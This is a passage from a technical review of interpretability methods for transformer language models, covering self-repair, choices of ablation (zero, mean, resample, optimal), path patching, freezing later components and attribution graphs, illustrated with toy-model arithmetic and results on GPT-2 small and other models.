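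They ran the same kind of experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the heads and named their roles. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. These were the third name mover, five heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups, and the negative name mover 10.7, whose slope was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. The other negative name mover, 11.10, responded nonlinearly, but its response became linear when the researchers fixed 10.7 along with the core, so the name movers had apparently been affecting it through 10.7.

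When Ahmad and colleagues repeated the true-or-false experiment on the models' base versions, the main counterweights still responded, so the compensation was present before instruction tuning. In Qwen, they restored 22% to 27% of the lost margin in the base model but only 9% to 10% after tuning. Their shares were also smaller after tuning in Gemma and Mistral. Some of these figures come from doses far beyond -1. Fine-tuning can thus change how strongly later components mask an earlier one without creating the masking. A component's own contribution may therefore have changed even if its total effect is the same before and after tuning.

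### Standing or recruited

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components oppose the core in the intact model, and an ablation removes that opposition rather than activating dormant components. On this account, real models are closer to version L of the toy model than to version S.

The two versions differ in what H does in the intact model. In version L, H writes 2 and causes B to write 1.8 less than it otherwise would, so the ablation effect of 0.2 correctly measures H's net contribution to the output. In version S, H supplies the full 2 while B writes nothing, and the ablation effect is only 0.2 because B acts as a spare and makes up for most of the loss when H is removed.

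In GPT-2 small, the name movers' net contribution to the intact margin is about 0.28 if every later component responds in proportion, as in version L. It is 2.52, nine times as large, if the later components respond only once the name movers are badly weakened. The seven straight lines support the lower figure, but they come from replacing the values of two name movers with their values on another prompt, while the 0.28 comes from setting all three to zero.

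McGrath and colleagues compared prompts and found more compensation where the direct effect was larger. This pattern could come from a component that always offsets part of another component's output. It could also come from a backup component that is inactive until the other is ablated and then replaces the lost output. Only a graded ablation, which removes the output in steps on the same prompt, can distinguish the two.

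Ahmad and colleagues' graded ablations rule out some kinds of spare, such as a unit that stays flat until the core has lost all its signal, which would fit their lines badly. But they took no measurements between +1 and +½, so a unit with an earlier threshold could look nearly linear. For instance, if H's value on the opposite prompt were -2, version S would begin to respond at a dose of +0.75, inside that gap.

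The measurements also do not show that the response is exactly linear. Joining the neighbouring points predicted the responses at +½ and -½ better than the fitted line did, and a gentle curve did better still. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the response is smooth and roughly straight. A line fitted to the other four doses typically missed the intact measurement by 18% of the unit's range. The error was almost as large at -1, so it looks more like general curvature than a threshold near the intact value.

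The IOI result is also somewhat fragile. After the lines were refitted without the intact measurement, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope, while a head in layer 8 now did, even though it comes before the name movers and cannot respond to them. With a different choice of reference values, all ten later heads had reliable slopes.

A component with a negative slope can also be a backup. Name mover 10.0 contributes to the right answer in the intact model, but it still counts as a counterweight because its contribution grows when 9.6 and 9.9 weaken. Backups that already contribute a little are counterweights for the same reason. A counterweight opposes the core's influence but need not oppose the right answer. Much of the disagreement over these heads is therefore about names, though it is still disputed whether some components contribute only after an ablation.

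Ahmad and colleagues do not rule that out. Their account does not cover a unit that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They chose units by the words those units promote or suppress, so they could have missed spares of another kind. Of the 81, 13 had no reliable slope in either direction. The main experiments cover one task and read the answer at a single position in the text, so the results might differ for text generation.

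Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling by the normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in the units they audited. Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%, but it is a share of a head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of a unit's change. The 4.5% is also limited because it comes from one prominent unit in each of three models, and because Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's activation for another value of similar or greater size instead of removing it. A swap need not shrink the residual stream, but they accept that deletion often does, and that the normalisation must then be controlled for separately.

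Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of giving the model activations that no text would produce. In the dose experiments, later units compensate even at doses between +1 and -1, where each core neuron stays between two values that it takes on real prompts. Extreme values therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although combining one prompt's text with another's activation is still artificial.

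There is good evidence that standing counterweights exist and account for some of what earlier studies recorded as repair. Results from one task and a selected set of units are not enough to show that they account for all of it.

### What a direct effect leaves out

Direct logit attribution is the projection of a component's output onto an answer's direction. It can mislead if later layers routinely erase most of what the component writes, because a large direct effect then describes a contribution that mostly doesn't reach the output. McGrath and colleagues argue that when an MLP layer is bound to undo part of an attention layer's effect, researchers also have to take the MLP layer's response into account.

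A researcher who ranked components by direct effect would overestimate H's total effect tenfold in version L but estimate it correctly in version S.

The projection is still a correct entry in the sum. The mistake in version L is to read H's entry as H's net contribution, when part of B's entry is a response to H. Erasure is also usually incomplete. Even at the layers where McGrath and colleagues found the strongest compensation, about 30% of the lost logit was not recovered. Some of the recovery came from attention layers writing more, not from MLP layers erasing less.

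A large direct effect is therefore a reason to look for later components that write in the opposite direction. But finding one does not establish erasure, because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, a third, earlier component could cause one head to write for a token and another to write against it without either head affecting the other. To show that the later head is erasing, a researcher has to change the earlier head's output and check that the later head's output changes with it.

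Ahmad and colleagues also object that the projection becomes less reliable the further a component is from the end of the model. They think this is why earlier studies, which all relied on the projection, found compensating components only in the late layers. In their own experiments, they measure each later unit by its total effect, which includes its effects through other components. But they chose the units by projecting output weights onto words, so they too could overlook a compensating component whose output is not meaningful until a later layer has processed it.

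## Zero, mean and resample ablation

In the experiments on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros, Wang and colleagues used averages, and Ahmad and colleagues used values from another prompt. The choice matters because later components receive the replacement as input, so they may respond to it as well as to the loss of the original output.

### What the replacement keeps and adds

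Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, called the donor, and researchers usually repeat the experiment with several donors and average the results. If the donor is a near-copy of the original prompt with the key detail changed, researchers often call the method counterfactual ablation.

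| Method | What it keeps of the component's information | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | A value that the component may never produce |
| Mean | Whatever is the same throughout the reference set | A blend that no single prompt produces |
| Resample | Whatever the donor has in common with the prompt | The donor's own details |
| Counterfactual | Everything that the edit leaves unchanged | The changed detail |

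On the prompt about Mary and John, for instance, zeroing the output of name mover 9.6 would remove its support for "Mary" and any support it gives to names in general. Replacing the output with its average over prompts with many different names would remove the support for "Mary" but keep the general support for names. Replacing it with the output from a donor prompt about Anna and Paul would also keep the general support, but would add support for "Anna".

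The right ablation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, suggest zero ablation if the explanation should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. They suggest mean ablation if the researcher takes it as given that the model will output a name and wants to explain only how it selects which one.

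Zero and resample ablation give different results in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program rather than from training. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the position of each token, which it receives through a direct connection from the input. Resample ablation replaces the values along this connection with those from another text, which does no damage because positions are the same in every text. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

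An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and one other. All three methods used resample ablation, but the study compared their results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, and they seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit needed under resample ablation, all three methods had recovered it perfectly.

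The same problem could arise in model diffing. Suppose fine-tuning makes a component push replies towards flattery, whatever the prompt. The component's average output contains the whole push, and so does its output on any donor prompt. Mean and resample ablation would leave the new behaviour intact, even if nothing masks the component. Zero ablation would remove the push, and a replacement taken from the model before fine-tuning could too.

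### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deletion, in which an ablation harms a prediction by removing information the model needs, and spoofing, in which it does so by inserting misleading information. A donor's output may cause the model to treat one prompt as if it were another. It may also conflict with the outputs of the intact components, producing combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

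A single donor prompt is the most likely to introduce specific false information. An average over varied prompts is less likely to point to one wrong answer, but it may be a value the component never takes. Zero is not necessarily neutral, because nothing in training requires a component to output zero when it has nothing to contribute. If a neuron normally outputs 3 and rarely outputs 0, later components may respond to the zero as a strong signal.

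Matched donors reduce the conflict because they share most of their words with the original prompt. IOI experiments often use the same sentence with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so neither name in the first clause is the right answer, while the grammar and the setting stay the same. But a researcher has to invent suitable pairs for each task, and Li and Janson point out that some tasks may not have any. A matched donor also depends on the original prompt, so it may carry information that the ablation should remove.

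### Changes in the size of the residual stream

A replacement can also affect the output through its size, since the final normalisation amplifies the remaining logits when the residual stream shrinks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compares the three methods on head 2 of the last attention layer in Pythia-160M. Rushing and Nanda counted how often each method caused this amplification on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect.

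| Replacement | Share of tokens with amplified logits |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The order makes sense given the lengths of the replacement vectors. A donor's output has an ordinary length, an average tends to be shorter because outputs that point in different directions partly cancel, and a vector of zeros has zero length. However, the percentages count tokens and do not measure how strong the amplification was. Rushing and Nanda also picked this head because it shows the effect well.

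Zeroing a helpful head in this layer could even raise the correct token's logit. The paper's appendix reports that zeroing a head in the last layer can shrink the residual stream by around 5%, which indicates how large the rescaling can be. If the correct token has a logit of 10, this rescaling would cancel the loss of a direct effect of 0.5. If the margin between two answers is 2, it would cancel the loss of a direct effect of only 0.1.

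Zero ablation is not always this disruptive. In GPT-2 small, zeroing head 11.3 changed the scale more than the other two methods did. For another head in the same layer (labelled 11.11 in the appendix's text but 11.10 in the caption), all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts. Researchers can't infer the size of the problem from the method alone, but they can measure it by recording the normalisation scale before and after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

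### Where each ablation falls on the dose scale

The dose scale offers a more direct comparison for tasks in which every prompt has a partner with the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues write $m$ for the midpoint between a component's activations on the two prompts. They write $\Delta$ for the activation on the partner minus the activation on the prompt under study. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

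$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where +1 leaves the component intact and -1 gives it the partner's value. Zero ablation sets $v$ to 0, so its dose is $2m/\Delta$.

In the earlier example, the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 3, and $\Delta$ is -4 for the true statement and +4 for the false one.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
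|---|---|---|
| Zero | -1.5 | +1.5 |
| An average of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A donor at 5 | +1 | -1 |
| A donor at 1 | -1 | +1 |

On the true statement, zero ablation pushes the neuron past the value it takes for the opposite answer. On the false statement, it strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove, because low activation in this neuron indicates "false". Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, this was rarely true of the neurons that contributed much to the decision.

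Suppose further that each unit of activation moves the margin by 1 towards "true". Zero ablation then has a total effect of 5 on the true statement and -1 on the false one, while mean ablation has a total effect of 2 on both. The average effect is 2 with either method. Any fixed replacement gives the same average, as long as the output responds in proportion to the activation and the researcher weights both prompts equally. If the equally weighted averages differ between zero and mean ablation, the model's response must be nonlinear.

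For mean ablation, the dose depends on the reference set. If the set has equal numbers of prompts for each answer, the dose averages 0 across pairs. If a share $q$ of the reference prompts has the same answer as the prompt under study, the dose averages $2q - 1$. For example, if three quarters of the reference prompts have the same answer, the average dose is +0.5 and half of the signal remains.

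Individual pairs can also be far from the average. If the reference mean is 3 but a particular pair has activations of 4.0 and 3.6, mean ablation gives the first prompt a dose of -4. The formula divides by the contrast between the two prompts, so a small contrast produces a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction, well outside the range where they had found roughly linear responses.

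In resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor. In a balanced set of prompts from the same task, a donor with the same answer gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while a donor with the opposite answer gives a dose near -1. The average dose is close to 0, but hardly any single run has a dose near 0. Results that vary between donors may therefore reflect different doses rather than random noise.

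When resample ablation takes its replacement activations from ordinary text, the average change to a component's output depends on what the component usually outputs on such text. If a specialised neuron is nearly inactive on ordinary text, resampling it amounts to zero ablation plus some noise. Two researchers could therefore both report a "resample ablation" but have run very different experiments, because they took replacement activations from different kinds of text.

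### How a stronger ablation can hide a component

The toy model shows how these differences affect self-repair. In the intact run, head H adds 2 to the answer's logit. Suppose that H's average output is 1 and that resampling from an opposing donor changes its output to -1.

| | Mean: H at 1 | Zero: H at 0 | Opposing donor: H at -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Version L: logit after ablation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
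| Version L: total effect | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Version L: share repaired | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Version S: logit after ablation | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Version S: total effect | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Version S: share repaired | 60% | 90% | 100% |

In version L, B compensates for the same fraction of every loss, so a harsher ablation has a larger total effect. In version S, B adds 1.2 for every 1 that H falls below 1.5, so the mildest ablation in the table has the largest total effect and the harshest has none.

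If a researcher zeroed a flagged component in version S, saw little change, and tried a harsher replacement to be sure, she would become more confident of the wrong conclusion. The reversal doesn't require extreme activations. If H writes -2 on the opposite-answer prompt, the three replacements correspond to doses of +0.5, 0 and -0.5, all within the range between two real prompts.

Averaging over donors can also make resample ablation differ from mean ablation. Suppose half the donors leave H at 2 and half set it to 0, so that H's mean is again 1. The average total effect over these donors is 0.1 in both versions. Mean ablation also gives 0.1 in version L, but it gives 0.4 in version S. Averaging the effects of many replacements gives the same result as replacing H with the average value only if the model responds linearly.

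The direct effect must also be calculated with the same replacement as the total effect. A researcher who ablated H to its mean but used the full projection of 2 as its direct effect would calculate 80% repair in version S instead of 60%.

Comparing ablations can therefore give evidence about the type of masking, though neither of the following results is conclusive by itself. If the share repaired stays about the same across several ablation strengths, that fits a component that later parts of the model always counteract. If the share grows as the ablation gets stronger, that fits a backup that activates only past a threshold, although rescaling by the normalisation could produce a similar pattern.

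### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output on every prompt with the constant $a^*$ that changes the model's predictions least. This constant minimizes $g(a)$, the average difference between the intact model's predictions and its predictions when the component always outputs $a$. No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent.

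The minimum of $g$ is by definition no higher than the damage from zero ablation, $g(0)$, or from mean ablation, $g$ at the mean. It is also no higher than the damage from resample ablation when donors are drawn independently of the prompt, because that damage is the average of $g(a)$ over the donors' values. Like these three methods, replacing the component's output with the minimizing value gives the model no information about the prompt through that component. Li and Janson therefore attribute all the extra damage from the three methods to spoofing.

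The tests covered the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The first row of figures gives the median component's damage under optimal ablation as a percentage of its damage under each other method. The second row shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from matched donors with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
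|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal damage as a share of this method's | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with matched donors | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation was thus avoidable without giving the model any information about the prompt. This is compatible with the finding that zero ablation can make a helpful head look useless, because the two results use different measures. Li and Janson measure how far the model's predictions shift in any direction, while most studies of self-repair measure one answer's logit or the margin between two answers, which can stay almost the same while other predictions change. Li and Janson's measure also doesn't distinguish components that help the right answer from those that hurt it, since removing either kind changes the predictions.

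Optimal ablation also separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than random noise did in tests of factual recall. Li and Janson hid the subject in prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by either adding random noise to its embeddings, as earlier researchers had done, or replacing them with an optimal constant. They then restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

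Despite these advantages, optimal ablation is a poor test for masked components. It selects the replacement that harms the model's performance least, and self-repair can be what limits the harm. In version S of the toy model, setting H to -1 leaves the logit at its intact value of 2, so -1 would count as an optimal replacement if only that prompt were considered. A small effect under optimal ablation is good evidence that the model can perform well without the component's information about the prompt, but not that the component does nothing in the intact model.

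The constant can also carry information that applies to the whole task, such as that the answer should be a name. Li and Janson's claim that the extra damage comes entirely from spoofing therefore holds only if such information doesn't count as part of the component's contribution. For the component that always pushes towards flattery, the optimal constant would probably reproduce that push.

### How much the choice matters in practice

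Circuit research gives some idea of how much results depend on these decisions. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the original margin remains. Wang and colleagues got 87% for their IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the procedure.

Ablating with individual donors gave lower scores than ablating with averages. The difference was statistically significant for whole components, but not for ablations of only the connections between them. Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. This fits the first result, because an average over one prompt is a resample ablation, and an average over a few prompts still carries some of their details. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per sentence template.

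Other choices also affected the scores. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues also limited the circuit to particular token positions, which best matches its original description, the median score was well over 100%. Extending the ablation to every position lowered the scores. The replacement value is therefore only one of several reasons two studies might disagree. Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of settings.

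Li and Janson also found large differences when they searched for the best circuits under each method. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, optimal ablation of the remaining connections did 62% less damage than mean ablation and 88% less than resample ablation. Under optimal ablation, keeping the best circuit did only 29% less damage than keeping the circuit of the same size that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other methods, keeping even smaller circuits did 84% to 85% less damage than keeping the one found by hand.

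Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since the handmade circuit came from a careful study and probably contains the important parts. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because they judge the circuits by the same damage that they fit the constants to minimise, so the comparison favours optimal ablation. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that automatic searches give different circuits under different ablations because the doses differ, but have not tested this.

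Mean and resample ablation sometimes give similar results. For the successor head in Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found that predictions that continue a sequence made up 27% of the total effect under mean ablation and 30% under resample ablation. The shares were also similar for acronyms (8.2% and 6.5%) and for predictions that skip ahead in a sequence (10% and 11%).

These donors came from ordinary text, where the next word seldom continues a sequence, so a random donor would rarely make the head write a competing answer. This may explain the agreement. The figures are shares of the damage, so they show only that both methods identify the same main function for the head, not that both find the same amount of self-repair.

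### What to report

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely. For a single component, this means giving the replacement value, the token positions and whether the normalisation could change in response. If the replacement comes from other prompts, readers also need to know their source, their number and what share had the same answer as the prompt under study. If prompts come in pairs with opposite answers, the researcher can calculate the dose for each one and report the range.

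A circuit can match the full model on average while failing on many individual prompts, so the spread across prompts matters as much as the average. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50%, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher on prompts that name the giver first. Similarly, a component with a total effect near zero might help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half.

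Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose an ablation reduces the margin from 4 to 3 on one prompt and raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 on another. Dividing the average margin after the ablation by the average before it gives 85%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt's margin was almost zero before the ablation. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the IOI data when they averaged the percentages. Reporting direct and total effects in logits for each prompt, with the same replacement for both, avoids the problem. It also shows whether a small average comes from consistently small effects or from large ones that cancel.

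## Path patching and freezing later components

Later components may respond to whatever replacement value a researcher chooses. Freezing them prevents this by holding their outputs at the values from the intact run. Path patching uses freezing to change what a component sends along one route while all its other routes carry the original signal.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. The researcher picks a sender, the head whose output she will change, and a receiver, the place where the change may arrive. She also needs a donor prompt, which for IOI was the same sentence with three unrelated names.

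1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Start a new run on the original prompt. Give the sender its output from the donor prompt, and hold every other head at its stored output from the original prompt.
3. When this run reaches the receiver, store the value that arrives there.
4. Run the original prompt again with only the receiver changed to the stored value, and let everything after the receiver respond.
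5. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact run.

Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver, which led them to the name movers and the negative name movers. Using the name movers' queries as the receiver then led them to the S-inhibition heads, and using the S-inhibition heads' values led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

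When the receiver is the final residual stream, no later component can respond, so the result is the sender's direct effect. In the toy model, setting H to zero while freezing B gives a direct effect of 2 in both versions.

However, Wang and colleagues froze only the attention heads. The MLP layers and the normalisation still responded, so what they call a direct effect includes the sender's effects through MLP layers. If B were an MLP layer, their procedure would let it compensate and give 0.2 instead of 2. This could matter a great deal in a model like the one McGrath and colleagues studied, where MLP layers did nearly all the repair after some ablations. To measure a direct effect in the strict sense, the researcher has to freeze the MLP layers too.

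### Receivers inside the model

Path patching can detect the repair of intermediate signals, which can't be detected by subtracting the total effect from the direct effect. For example, one early head may replace another's signal to the name movers. To test for this, the researcher makes the name movers' queries the receiver. If changing an early head alters those queries a lot when the heads in between are frozen, but hardly at all when they are free to change, then other heads are making up for the missing signal.

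For this purpose, it is safer to measure the change at the receiver than at the logits. Everything after the receiver responds to the patch in step 4, so if the patched queries make 9.6 and 9.9 copy the wrong name, later heads such as 10.7 may offset some of the effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues measured changes at both the receiver and the logits. When they patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

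### Any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. In their smallest example, a network has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to what it received. Numbering each appearance of the input $x$ gives

$$\text{output} = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

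Each numbered copy starts one path. To change only the path that passes through both layers, the researcher sets $x_3$ to the donor input and leaves the other copies unchanged. The layer $f_0$ then runs twice, once on each input, so that $f_1$ receives the changed value while the final sum receives the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is the deterministic form of Pearl's path-specific effect.

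They mostly use the method to test a claim about which paths matter. They keep the original input on those paths, put the donor input on all the others, and check whether the output stays the same. In a small attention-only model, they tested the textbook account of how two induction heads continue a repeated phrase. On a scale where 0% is as bad as ignoring both heads and 100% is a perfect match on every example, the paths in that account scored 28.2%. Adding more paths, some of which the heads used for a different kind of copying, raised the score to 73.5%.

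Such tests can make a masked component look important or unimportant, depending on whether its paths are changed separately or together. If $f_0(x)$ is roughly $-x$ on the tested prompts, changing either path to the output alone makes a large difference, but changing both together makes almost none because they cancel. H's two paths in the toy model, with effects of 2 and -1.8, nearly cancel in this way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that such a pair is unimportant, but only for the prompts tested, since the paths may not cancel on others.

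Redundancy causes a similar problem. If identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any set of paths that contains a majority of them will pass the test, even if it leaves out the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that a good score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that the list is complete.

### Measuring compensation by subtraction

Freezing also lets a researcher measure how much of the damage from an ablation the rest of the model compensates for. The researcher ablates the component three times with the same replacement, changing only which parts of the model can respond.

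In the earlier example, the head has a direct effect of 1 on a logit of 10, and the normalisation multiplies the remaining logit by 1.02 if no later component responds. Now suppose later components are free to respond, and they add 0.5 to the logit and restore some of the residual stream's size, so the multiplier is only 1.01.

| Later components | Final normalisation | Logit after ablation | Effect |
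|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 10 - 1 = 9 | 1 |
| Frozen | Free | 1.02 × 9 = 9.18 | 0.82 |
| Free | Free | 1.01 × 9.5 = 9.595 | 0.405 |

Freeing the normalisation reduces the effect by 0.18, the repair that rescaling alone would provide. Freeing the later components reduces it by another 0.415. The two reductions add up to 0.595, the head's total self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes the same comparison between a frozen and a free normalisation, but its published shares come from Rushing and Nanda's breakdown by direct effects, which assigns the remainder to the normalisation. In the example, this breakdown assigns 0.5 to later components and 0.095 to the normalisation, for the same total of 0.595. The shares differ because the components' response also enlarges the residual stream, which undoes part of the rescaling. Freezing subtracts this loss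 from the components' share, while Rushing and Nanda's calculation subtracts it from the normalisation's share. Studies that use different splits may therefore report different shares for the same model.

### Locating the repair

To find where the repair happens, the researcher can freeze every later layer and then release the layers one at a time. If the effect drops when a layer is released, that layer is compensating.

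The order in which frozen components are released matters when one compensating component reads another's output. Suppose a head writes 2 to the answer, and a later component, C, adds 1 when that head is ablated. A component after C, called D, adds 0.4 for each unit missing from the combined output of the head and C. The table gives the effect of ablating the head for each combination of C and D being frozen or released.

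| | C frozen | C free |
|---|---|---|
| **D frozen** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **D free** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Releasing C before D attributes 1.0 of the repair to C and 0.4 to D, while the reverse order attributes 0.6 to C and 0.8 to D. Releasing layers from early to late is usually better, because each layer then responds to the input it would receive in an ordinary ablation.

A quicker test is to freeze only the suspected backup, but this can underestimate how much that component compensates. In the ordinary ablation, C adds 1. Freezing C raises the effect from 0.6 to 1.2, a difference of only 0.6, because D does more when C can't respond.

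Such chains occur in real models too. In GPT-2 small, the name movers seem to affect head 11.10 by way of 10.7.

### Limits of freezing

A frozen run combines activations that the model would never produce together. B's output still reflects H's original output, which the ablation has replaced. This does little harm when the final residual stream is the receiver, since only the normalisation and the unembedding act on the mixture. A receiver inside the model takes the mixture as input and may behave strangely. Rushing and Nanda still recommend path patching to keep an ablation from pushing a model too far from its usual activations, which is reasonable because fewer components receive the replacement value.

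The choice of replacement also matters as much in path patching as in ordinary ablation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", varying the number from 0 to 100. The intact model put 88.1% of its probability on another number. This fell to 82.5% when head 5.6 received its input from a version of the prompt with random noise added, but was 88.0% when the input came from a prompt with a different number. They suspect that the head helps the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen. Changing the number preserves that information, so a researcher who used only those replacements would have missed this role.

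Freezing also does not show whether a later component replaces a contribution or always cancels it. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Freezing B gives identical results in both versions of the toy model, so the researcher still needs a graded ablation with B left free to distinguish them.

### Freezing only the attention patterns

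A researcher can also freeze only part of the later computation. One common choice is to fix the attention patterns, so that each head uses the same attention weights as in the intact run. The values that the heads move between positions can still change, and so can the outputs of the MLP layers. Comparing this run with an ordinary ablation shows how much of the effect depends on changes in where heads attend.

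In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ran this comparison at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They copied the entire residual stream at one position from a donor prompt into the original run and measured how far the answer moved towards the donor's. Summed over all the places tested, 90% of the effect remained when attention was frozen.

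Attention mattered more for replacements learned through training. Tanyel and Ayvaz also used distributed alignment search, which copies only the donor's value along one direction in the residual stream. They trained that direction to make the model give the donor's answer. Freezing attention removed 39% of the summed effect of these learned directions, and 58% of the amount by which they exceeded the effect of copying the whole state.

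One example is the verb in the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying the whole state from a review of the opposite sentiment moved the answer by 0.09 of the amount that changing the entire input would. Changing the state only along the learned direction moved it by 0.86, but by only 0.09 with attention frozen. Most of this effect came from changes in later attention that copying the whole state did not cause. A large effect from an optimised replacement can therefore depend on responses in later components that the natural activation would not produce.

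Attention may still play a large part in self-repair despite the 0.90 figure. Copying a whole state replaces the combined output of many components, and increases and decreases can cancel in a sum over many places. The result for a single head may also be very different. In GPT-2 small, the name movers seem to influence later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend, so freezing the attention patterns would probably block much of the compensation there. It would not block compensation by MLP layers.

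### Attribution graphs

Freezing attention and normalisation also lets researchers map direct effects between parts much smaller than heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

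The transcoder is an imperfect substitute. When Ameisen and colleagues used it in place of the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns and the normalisation's divisors at their original values. The substitute then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum:

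$$\text{input to feature } t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature, word embedding or error term, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ with everything else frozen. Each term is an edge in the attribution graph and gives the direct effect of $s$ on $t$, compared with setting $s$ to zero. Effects that pass through other features appear as chains of edges. The graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, typically keeping about a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

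Such a graph can reveal masking by a component that counteracts another in the intact run, but it misses backups that are inactive until an ablation. For version L of the toy model, the graph would have edges of +2 from H to the logit, -1.8 from H to B, and -0.8 from B to the logit, showing that H drives a component that works against it. For version S, the graph would not include B, because it contains only active features and B is inactive in the intact run.

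The graphs also omit influence that works by changing attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly wrote "DAG". The graph showed very little influence from "National" on the answer. They suggest that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain. If the name movers in GPT-2 small mask each other by changing attention patterns, a graph would omit that effect too.

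### Checking the graphs in the full model

A graph can describe the substitute perfectly and still be wrong about the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for an image generator, notes that an ablation in the substitute would agree with the graph by definition. To check its graphs, it ablates one feature at a time in the original model and compares the change in every other feature of the graph with the influence the graph predicted.

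Ameisen and colleagues also intervene in the original model. They change a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, then let the later layers respond. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote words starting with "DA". They also gave the sum 36 + 59 to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed only the ones digit of its answer, from 95 to 98. They judge the results broadly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

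Extending the range of layers can also locate the features that pass a signal on, because the MLP layers inside the range cannot respond to the change. The "Analytics" features mostly act through other features in layers 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of the "Analytics" features on the answer to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range covered more of those later layers.

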